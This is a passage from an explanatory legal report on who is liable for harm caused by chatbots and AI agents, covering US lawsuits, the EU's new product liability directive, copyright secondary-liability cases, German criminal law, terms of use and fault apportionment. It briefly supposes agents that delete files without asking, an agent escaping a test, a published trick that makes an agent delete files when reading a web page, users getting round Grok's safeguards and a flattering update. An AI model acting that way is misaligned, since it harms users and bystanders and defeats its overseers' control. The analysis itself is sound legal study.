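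Developers can also raise a version of this defence when a user attacks someone else. Plaintiffs in three Florida suits allege that ChatGPT contributed to the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A library would have a similar defence if a borrower used its chemistry book to poison someone.

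This argument is strongest when the system supplied neutral facts and had no sign of what the user intended, and weaker when the plaintiff says the design produced the decision itself. A later act does not normally excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the design unsafe. If a chatbot needs a crisis safeguard because distressed users may harm themselves, a user's self-harm cannot automatically excuse the lack of one. The family must still prove that the safeguard would probably have changed what happened.

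The two suits over Soelberg's acts may test this for both a user and a third party. His estate has to explain why he is not responsible for what he did. His mother's estate does not have that difficulty, since she had no part in his conversations with ChatGPT, but it must still connect OpenAI's design to her son's decision to kill her.

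## The European Union's new product liability rules for software

European legislators have mostly settled whether a chatbot is a product, a question American judges are still deciding case by case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective software, including AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected the date in May.

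The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

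Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, claimants there have to use the old one, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new rules. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly cover software sold on its own.

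No court has applied the new rules yet, so the only guides to how they will work for AI are the directive's articles and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start.

### Software, services and information

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, software includes AI systems and counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Character Technologies' argument that its app was a service would therefore probably fail in the EU.

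The same recital contains an exception that developers will use: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot that recommends mixing bleach with descaler is not a defective product either.

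The injured user can reply, as the American families do, that the complaint is about the chatbot's design. This reply seems stronger when the chatbot lacks a whole kind of safeguard than when it gets a single fact wrong. The exception matters less for AI agents, because deleting a file is an action the software takes rather than information it provides.

The directive also treats a company as a product's manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on the product, even if another company developed it (Article 4(10)). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the deployer's product or from the deployer's instructions (Article 11(1)(f)). If a manufacturer is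 outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

### The safety that people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Expected safety is judged by what the public at large may expect, not by what the injured person believed. This test is close to the American consumer expectations test, and the claimant does not have to present an alternative design.

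It is unclear what the public is entitled to expect of a chatbot. A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect reliable answers, because most people have heard that chatbots invent things. Recital 31 weakens this argument, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could also interpret "entitled" as requiring more than users have learned to accept.

The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recital's examples are a lapse in concentration and the behaviour of children. An employee who clicks through a confirmation screen without reading it is close to the first example, and a teenager who ignores a minimum age in the terms of service is close to the second.

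The court must also consider how the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects it. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, but developers add memory and new tools to the service around it. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The experts at the Getty trial agreed that engineers cannot control everything a model does, but that argument would therefore do little to help a developer, although the claimant would still have to establish a defect.

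A better model does not by itself make an older one defective (Article 7(3)). Otherwise, developers would have a reason to delay improvements.

### Responsibility for updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted chatbot keeps it while the service runs. If an update makes a safe chatbot dangerously flattering, the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the first version did not have this defect.

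A developer can also be liable for damage caused by a missing update. Suppose researchers publish a trick that makes an agent delete private files when it reads a certain web page, and the developer doesn't fix the weakness for three months. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but the developer is liable for the damage if the product is defective without one. The developer may not be liable if it supplies a fix and the owner of the device fails to install it.

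The 1985 rules still apply to a chatbot released in 2025, but under recital 40 of the new directive, a substantial modification through an update counts as a new release. An update that substantially modified the chatbot in 2027 would therefore bring it under the new directive.

Developers may put more hope in the defence in Article 11(1)(e), which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, including knowledge that emerges while the company still controls the product, rather than what the company knew. A developer might argue that nobody can predict a model's every action. A claimant would reply that the defect is the general tendency to take destructive actions, which a developer can find by testing and which Anthropic has reported in its own models. The claimant's description of the defect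 seems better, at least for failures of a familiar kind. Member states may also, within limits, abolish the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland is continuing to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

### Evidence and presumptions

Article 10(1) still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, although the developer holds most of the documents. Article 9 therefore lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the developer to compile the material into an understandable form, so the developer cannot simply hand over masses of test logs.

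Either side can request disclosure, so a developer could ask for the claimant's conversations with the chatbot. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by anyone who is not a party to the case. A claimant who sues only the deployer may therefore be unable to obtain the developer's test results.

Article 10 also contains several presumptions. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to;
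- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, for which the recital gives the example of an exploding glass bottle.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

The most important presumption for AI is in Article 10(4). It applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the disputed point is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and cases in which proof would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulties exist, but does not have to prove them or give that explanation.

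This can make a large difference, because national courts often require a high degree of probability. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that an agent was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the loss. If "likely" means more probable than not, the court could presume both, although the chance that both are true is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The defendant can rebut either presumption and usually has the best evidence to do it. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly should therefore be in a much better position than one that has not.

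Countries may apply this rule differently. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and doubts whether the directive allows it.

### When the user is also to blame

The directive does not make someone liable just for using a product. A user may be liable for carelessness under national law, but under Article 13(1) this does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a user's careless instruction leads a defective agent to delete a neighbour's holiday photos, the neighbour can claim the whole loss from the developer.

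If the user's own photos are lost, Article 13(2) lets the court reduce or refuse compensation because the user was at fault in giving a sloppy instruction. The same instruction is not a ground for reducing the neighbour's compensation, but it may still affect whether the neighbour's claim succeeds, since the developer will argue that the agent did what its user told it to do and was not defective.

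### When fine-tuning makes a business the manufacturer

Many businesses fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer.

Product safety law may define which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, Article 4(18) requires that the change affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. Oddly, a developer who carefully lists what customers might do with a model may therefore keep more of the responsibility than one who never considered it.

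A furniture shop that trains a chatbot to answer in a friendlier tone has probably not modified it substantially. If the shop used the developer's fine-tuning service, the change is arguably within the developer's control, because Article 4(5) includes in that control modifications that the manufacturer authorises. The shop might still count as a manufacturer because it put its name on the chatbot.

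A clinic that downloads a general model, trains it to recommend doses and offers it to patients has given the model a new purpose and a new hazard, and the developer may know nothing about it. The clinic could argue that the developer consented because the model's licence allowed modification. Under Recital 18, merely not prohibiting a component's integration does not amount to consent. An express licence goes further, but it is unclear whether it amounts to consent.

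Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect (Article 11(1)(g)). This rule is much easier to apply to a car with a new engine and faulty brakes than to a neural network, because fine-tuning can alter weights that the model uses for all its answers. A business would be wise to test a model before fine-tuning it and keep the results, since it may later have to prove that the dangerous behaviour was already there.

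A company that uses the model only in-house may still count as a manufacturer. Article 4(10) also covers companies that develop a product for their own use, which could include a firm whose fine-tuned warehouse agent injures a visitor.

### What the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for the types of damage listed in Article 6. The article covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which would include much of what the families suing OpenAI and Character Technologies describe. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

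The rule for data is stricter than the rule for other property. If a freelance translator uses a laptop both for work and for films, the rules cover damage to the laptop but not to a file used for both purposes. The EU's stated reason, in recital 22, is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The directive does not create liability for privacy violations, discrimination, or pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage of the listed kinds. Harm to reputation is not on the list either, so the Munich publisher that Google's overview described as dubious would still have to rely on other law.

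Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying free software can still be a commercial activity, for example if a company does so in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that publishes a model's weights for free and hopes to profit from their popularity. If a business builds a hobbyist's free model into its product, the business, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

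In the file-deletion case, these limits mean the supplier can recover nothing under the directive. If the supplier is a company, it cannot claim at all. If it is a sole trader, it cannot recover for the deleted records, because they were professional data, or for the missed orders, because they were a financial loss that followed from the deletion.

Suppose instead that one of the supplier's employees had stored wedding photos on the same server. The directive covers private data, so the employee could claim the cost of recovering the photos, unless a backup made recovery free. National law would determine whether the employee could also get money for distress. The employee would have to prove that an agent which deletes files without asking is defective, though disclosure and perhaps the presumptions would help. The business's vague instruction would not reduce the award. The employee therefore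 has a much better claim for the photos than the supplier has for the $100,000.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The supplier can still sue under national law, which the directive leaves in place, but will usually have to prove fault without the help with evidence that the directive gives claimants. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

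The proposal covered claims by companies and people for any kind of damage that national law recognised. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. A tool for clearing storage would probably not have been high-risk, in which case the supplier could have used only the presumption about causation, and only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The supplier would still have had to prove fault.

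On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Stanciuc quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger whose manufacturer has to pay. The new directive already treats AI and chargers much alike for injuries and damage to private property, so the disagreement is about the losses and situations it leaves out. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 law on the safety of AI systems. But the AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and a fine would not pay for the supplier's records.

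Van Sparrentak also wants the new law to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a similar concern about AI agents that cause harm before their commercial release. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased agent escapes from a test and damages a stranger's computer could use that defence. The claimant might answer that the developer had already put the agent into service by using it in its own business.

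## Users who set out to cause harm, and contracts that shift the risk

Some users ask for an unlawful output on purpose, unlike most of those described so far. The business never meant to delete its supplier's records, and Stability's customers did not want watermarks. A user who asks on purpose is almost certainly responsible for the output, but it is less clear whether the developer must also answer for supplying the means. That would be secondary liability, which is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. Four US Supreme Court decisions about technology companies contain most of the modern tests for it.

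### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because customers used it to copy television broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony five to four, holding that the seller of copying equipment is not liable if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Mr. Rogers, a children's television host, had testified that he was happy for families to record his show. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says his testimony may have decided the case.

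In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against companies that distributed file-sharing software because they had promoted it for piracy, which the Court called inducement. The software also had lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that shut down after losing in court, and their advertising income grew with use of the software. They had also not tried to develop filters, although the Court noted that this would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

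In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack because the companies knew the group used their platforms and their algorithms promoted its posts. US anti-terrorism law imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack. The Supreme Court held that an aider must "consciously and culpably" take part in the wrong to help it succeed. It found that the companies had given the group no special treatment and that their link to the attack was too weak to make them liable.

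The latest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent of the record companies sent it 163,148 notices of piracy on particular connections. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox was not liable. Seven justices ruled that a copyright owner must show that the provider intended the infringement, and can do so only by proving that the provider encouraged it or that the service has no substantial lawful uses. Under this test, a provider is not liable merely because it knew about piracy and did too little to stop it.

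Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with this limit. She pointed out that an internet provider could now serve, without risking liability, a customer who says a stricter provider cut them off for piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. Under that doctrine, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen.

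*Cox* left open vicarious liability, which copyright law imposes on a company that can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court had cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI company that charges a flat subscription could make the same argument, though it has far more ability to supervise than Cox did.

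### What an AI developer knows and controls

Ochoa criticises the Court for treating a service like a product. Sony had no further involvement with a recorder after selling it, and could not know which customers would misuse it. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and may learn which of them misuse the service. The criticism applies more strongly to a company that hosts an AI model, because the company receives each request, produces the output and can refuse before producing it. Cox could not see what its subscribers were doing and could only disconnect a whole household.

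An AI developer can also block one kind of request and leave the rest of the service as it was. If Sony had lost, people who recorded programmes lawfully might have lost their recorders too. Lawful uses are therefore a weaker reason for excusing an unlawful use of an AI service than they were for Sony's recorders.

However, a developer cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented to an edit, or from a paragraph whether the user has a licence. Because software reads most requests, it is also debatable whether the company "knows" what its filter has flagged. A federal court moved towards saying that it does in a case described in Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The court let music publishers pursue a contributory infringement claim because Anthropic's guardrails had allegedly alerted the company to lyrics in its model's answers. Under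 that reasoning, a company could reduce its legal risk by not checking. *Cox* removes this problem in copyright law because knowledge is no longer enough for contributory liability, but it also removes one reason to act on what the filter finds.

AI companies have already benefited from *Cox*. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026), and in August a judge refused to let it add new theories. The image company Midjourney argues that *Cox* also defeats the film studios' contributory claim against it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects providers of general-purpose AI tools to be safe from secondary liability unless they market, design or otherwise steer the tools towards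 infringement (*Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, 2026).

A claim against Nvidia has survived a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs allege that Nvidia's toolkit for training language models included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing their books. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the case centred on those scripts, not the wider toolkit. If other courts also look at single features, a developer may not be able to defend a feature made for unlawful use by pointing to the product's other functions.

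All of this assumes that the user is the infringer. A court that treats the developer as the copier, as one in Munich did, does not need secondary liability. *Cox* also interprets copyright law, so it does not govern state-law claims over harassment, defective products or misleading advertising.

### Sexual images made with Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is part of SpaceX, now faces those kinds of claim. In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photos of other people into sexualised images. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a stranger could take a photo from someone's post, alter it and circulate the result on the same platform.

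When a supporter wrote that criticising Grok was like blaming a pen, Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*). His reply is right about the users, but the comparison is poor because Grok, unlike a pen, can refuse a request and publishes what it produces.

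An anonymous woman filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that she had posted a photo of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had posted a version showing her in a bikini. She alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the images if it had. This claim is about xAI's own design choices, so she does not have to prove that xAI meant to help anyone. A federal judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

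Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November, alleging that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. New Mexico sued about a week later and also named Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). In Britain, the company has denied liability in a lawmaker's suit over fake images of her, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). As of early December, no court seems to have decided whether xAI is responsible for the images.

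*Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company blamed users, saying they had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Oregon's attorney general said the companies had left out necessary safeguards and promoted this as "spicy mode", which would mean users had little to circumvent. If users only had to ask for the images, the misuse was easy to foresee, and the company has a much weaker case than if they had to defeat a well-designed safeguard.

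The promotion of spicy mode is also the closest parallel to the evidence in *Grokster*. But a company can advertise lawful adult content without encouraging anyone to undress a real person in an image, so the states would need to connect the advertising to the unlawful images.

The company could also claim immunity under Section 230, since users supplied the photos and the requests. That claim looks weak under the material contribution test, because the photos were harmless until Grok altered them.

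Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent, with fines of $500,000 (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). Because the law covers what a service lets users do, the state does not have to establish who created a particular image. xAI failed to have the law suspended, but the court has not yet decided whether it is constitutional.

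### Criminal liability in Germany

A prosecutor faces a different problem, because a developer's carelessness is usually not a crime. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked who commits an offence in Germany when a user deliberately generates child sexual abuse material. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and varied its details. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the variations separately, then resolved their disagreements.

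They concluded that the user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. That person could be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, since German criminal law does not apply to companies themselves. The offence requires intent, but recognising the risk and accepting it can be enough. This standard is less demanding than the one in *Cox*, which does not let a copyright owner infer intent from knowledge and inaction.

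A provider that hosts its model can learn about abuse and has to keep its safeguards up to date, because prosecutors would judge them as of each request. If users download the model and the provider has no further control, prosecutors would judge the safeguards as of the download. A researcher who leaves an old model in a permanent archive could therefore have a problem if someone downloads it years later, when its safeguards are no longer state of the art. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still recommend hosting, because it lets the provider correct mistakes.

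A ban on such images in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and may even help the prosecution by showing that the provider foresaw the risk. The study gives more weight to good safeguards. If they reduce the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely, whereas a provider with a ban and no safeguards is in a much worse position. This answers most of the concern that the rule seems harsh on providers that enforce their bans.

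The study finds that the EU's hosting exemption protects a provider that stores illegal images without knowing about them. That reading may be too generous to providers, because a court could treat generated images as the provider's own information, as the Munich court treated Suno's songs. A provider that knowingly sells stored images could become a main offender.

The study is an interpretation by four experts, who know of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. But in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached abuse material through its internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

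### When the user alters a downloaded model

Suppose a user downloads a general image model, trains it further to produce unlawful images and shares the new version. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that criminal liability for aiding later users then shifts mainly to whoever made the last change, because the original developer is further removed from the offence. They think the developer could still be liable, since its contribution may have made the offence possible.

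American copyright law would probably favour the developer even more. A company that publishes a model's weights and keeps no control over them is in much the same position as Sony after it sold a recorder. But lack of control does not excuse a company that promoted the unlawful use, just as it did not excuse Grokster.

What the user changed also matters. If the user added the ability to produce the unlawful image, the developer has a strong defence. If the model already had that ability and the user only removed a safeguard, a claimant could argue that a safeguard strangers can easily remove was never adequate for a downloadable model. One of the class actions over Grok now also names Stability AI, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), and a court may have to consider such arguments in that case.

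### Terms that make the user answer for everything

Developers try to settle these questions in advance by contract. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms and then compared their answers. All six services made users liable for their inputs and the outputs. None accepted any liability for outputs, and none explained how users could meet their responsibilities. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts.

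Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot see the system prompt or the filters, and can only reword their prompts and hope for a better result. They argue that the terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which protects consumers from terms that create a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. The objection is persuasive for a user who gets an unlawful output by accident, but much weaker for one who asked for it.

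A court would have to decide whether a particular term is unfair, but even a fair term binds only the people who agreed to it. A woman whose photo a stranger alters has made no contract with the developer, so a clause in the stranger's contract cannot take away her claim. The EU's new product liability directive goes further by barring manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract, even if that person is the user.

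The clause can still affect who pays in the end. Suppose the woman wins $100,000 from the developer. If the terms oblige the user to reimburse the developer, the developer can sue the user for that sum. If the user has only $5,000, the developer bears the other $95,000. The terms therefore shift less risk than they appear to, especially for a free service with millions of anonymous users.

In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was also facing suits that argued the company was responsible. The two positions are compatible, because both the user and xAI could be liable.

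Victims may also have accepted the terms. X's terms require users to sue it in northern Texas, and many of the people in the altered photos had X accounts, though KQED reports that one plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. In a New York case, xAI reportedly argued that a woman had agreed to its terms by asking Grok to remove images of her. Her lawyer replied that she had little choice, since Grok might otherwise have kept the images online and made more (*Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*). It would be strange for a victim to lose her choice of court by asking the company's own chatbot for help. A judge nevertheless ordered a New York suit over Grok images moved to Texas, and in July refused to pause the transfer (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

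### Copyright indemnities and blameless users

Business customers often get nearly the opposite terms. Under a copyright indemnity, the AI company promises to defend customers if a copyright owner sues them over an output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. In September 2023, Microsoft announced one for commercial users of its Copilot products, and Google and OpenAI followed within about two months.

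These promises have conditions. Microsoft required customers to use its built-in filters, and Google excluded those who deliberately tried to infringe. Providers also commonly exclude customers who had no right to the material they put in, or whose changes to the output caused the problem. A company that asks for a film character by name may therefore have no protection.

The conditions roughly test whether the customer was to blame. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, tries to make this idea mathematically precise. Copyright infringement in the United States generally does not depend on fault, so a user who publishes an output can be liable even without knowing that it copies a protected work. Cohen considers this unjust when the user had no practical way of finding out, and proposes an indemnification policy that assigns fault for such copying.

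Cohen imagines a "clean room" in which the developer trained the same model without a particular work or anything derived from it. A user who would very probably not have copied the work there is blameless. Cohen's standard limits the chance of copying to β in the clean room and κ with the real model. A training method meets the standard if every user who stays below β in the clean room also stays below κ with the real model. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it would copy it in either setting, so that copying is the user's fault.

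Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide such a guarantee. This technique adds random noise during training so that no single item in the data can influence the model much. In its simplest form, it multiplies the chance of copying any one work by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε measures how much influence an item can have. If ε is 2 and the chance in the clean room is one in a million, the chance with the real model is at most about seven in a million. This limit applies to one work, and the risks add up over a large catalogue.

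Cohen's definition concerns what caused the copying, not what the user wanted. GEMA's lawyers asked for lyrics by title, and a model that had never seen those lyrics could hardly have produced them. The lawyers therefore seem blameless under this definition, although they wanted the copy. The Munich court likewise found that they had not provoked the copying. A moral test of blame might give a different answer.

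The guarantee also requires data in which no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. A famous song's lyrics appear on many sites and in many quotations, so removing one copy from the training data would leave the rest. Cohen accepts that this requirement is unrealistic for the huge datasets used to train general models, but thinks it may be practical in some narrower settings.

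## Splitting the damages when both are at fault

In the cases described so far, courts mostly had to decide whether a company was responsible at all. Often more than one party will have been careless, perhaps including the victim, and the court must then divide the damages. Lawyers call this apportionment. State rules in the United States differ so much that the same percentages of fault can leave a victim with $90,000 in one state and nothing in another.

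Suppose the supplier in the file-deletion case loses $100,000 and sues both the developer and the business that used the agent. The court accepts that the law allows compensation for the deleted records. It finds the developer 50% at fault for leaving out a confirmation step, the business 40% at fault for its vague instruction, and the supplier 10% at fault for keeping no backup.

### What the supplier recovers

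Most states follow comparative negligence, under which the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, so the supplier can recover $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. A handful of states and Washington, D.C., still follow this rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*. Maryland's highest court kept the rule in 2013, in the case of a volunteer soccer coach who grabbed the crossbar of an unanchored goal, which fell and crushed his face. The jury found both him and the soccer association negligent, so he recovered nothing.

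How much of the $90,000 each defendant owes the supplier depends on the type of liability. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant. If the developer pays it all, it can claim $40,000 back from the business, a claim called contribution. The difference matters most when the business has no money, because its $40,000 share is then lost to the supplier under several liability but falls on the developer under joint and several liability.

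| Rule | The business can pay | The business is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence with several liability | $90,000 ($50,000 from the developer, $40,000 from the business) | $50,000 from the developer |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability | $90,000 from either one, which can claim the other's share back | $90,000 from the developer |
| Contributory negligence with either rule | Nothing | Nothing |

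If the business is insolvent, several liability leaves the supplier to bear the business's $40,000 share, while joint and several liability shifts it to the developer, even though the developer did not write the vague instruction. Oregon's compromise, set out in Public.Law's *ORS 31.610*, is for a court to redistribute an uncollectible share among the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The developer and the supplier were at fault in a ratio of 50 to 10, so the developer takes on five-sixths of the $40,000, and the supplier recovers about $83,333 in all. A developer that was no more than 25% at fault would owe nothing extra.

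Other states make a defendant jointly liable only above a threshold, often 51%. The developer in this case would fall just below it and owe $50,000. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from the business to the developer, the supplier could collect the full $90,000 from the developer. Many states also have a cut-off for the victim's own fault. Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), called this a "knife-edge problem", because a plaintiff who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing and one who is 49.9% at fault may get a great deal.

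Whether such a cut-off applies can depend on the type of claim. Colorado bars a negligence claim by a victim who was at least as careless as the defendant, but Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-406* exempts product liability claims from that rule. A supplier who was 60% at fault would therefore have a strong reason to argue that the agent is a defective product.

A plaintiff who sues only the developer can still be unable to recover an insolvent business user's share of the damages. Under Colorado's several liability statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, the developer can name the absent business as a party at fault, normally within 90 days of the start of the case. The jury then assigns the business a percentage of the fault, and the developer does not have to pay that share. The Colorado Court of Appeals' *Blakeland v Taghavi* applied the statute even to damage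 that the trial court had found indivisible.

European law is generally more favorable to the victim. An English court would also subtract the supplier's 10%, but the supplier could collect the remaining $90,000 from either defendant. German law likewise makes each joint wrongdoer liable for the full damages, though the calculation is more complicated when the victim is also to blame. Under the EU's product liability directive, a user's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a third party.

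American juries have already divided fault between the maker of an automated system and its user. In 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Florida at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled, and 33% on Tesla. Based on figures in CBT News, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct and are not reduced according to its share of the fault. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*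 (2026) announced a brief supporting Tesla.

A defendant with a small share of the fault may owe little of a large award. In another Florida crash, a young driver had persuaded a Tesla mechanic to remove a speed limiter that his parents had asked for. The jury awarded $10.5 million but found Tesla only 1% responsible, so the company owed $105,000, as WLRN (2025) reported.

### When jurors blame the software

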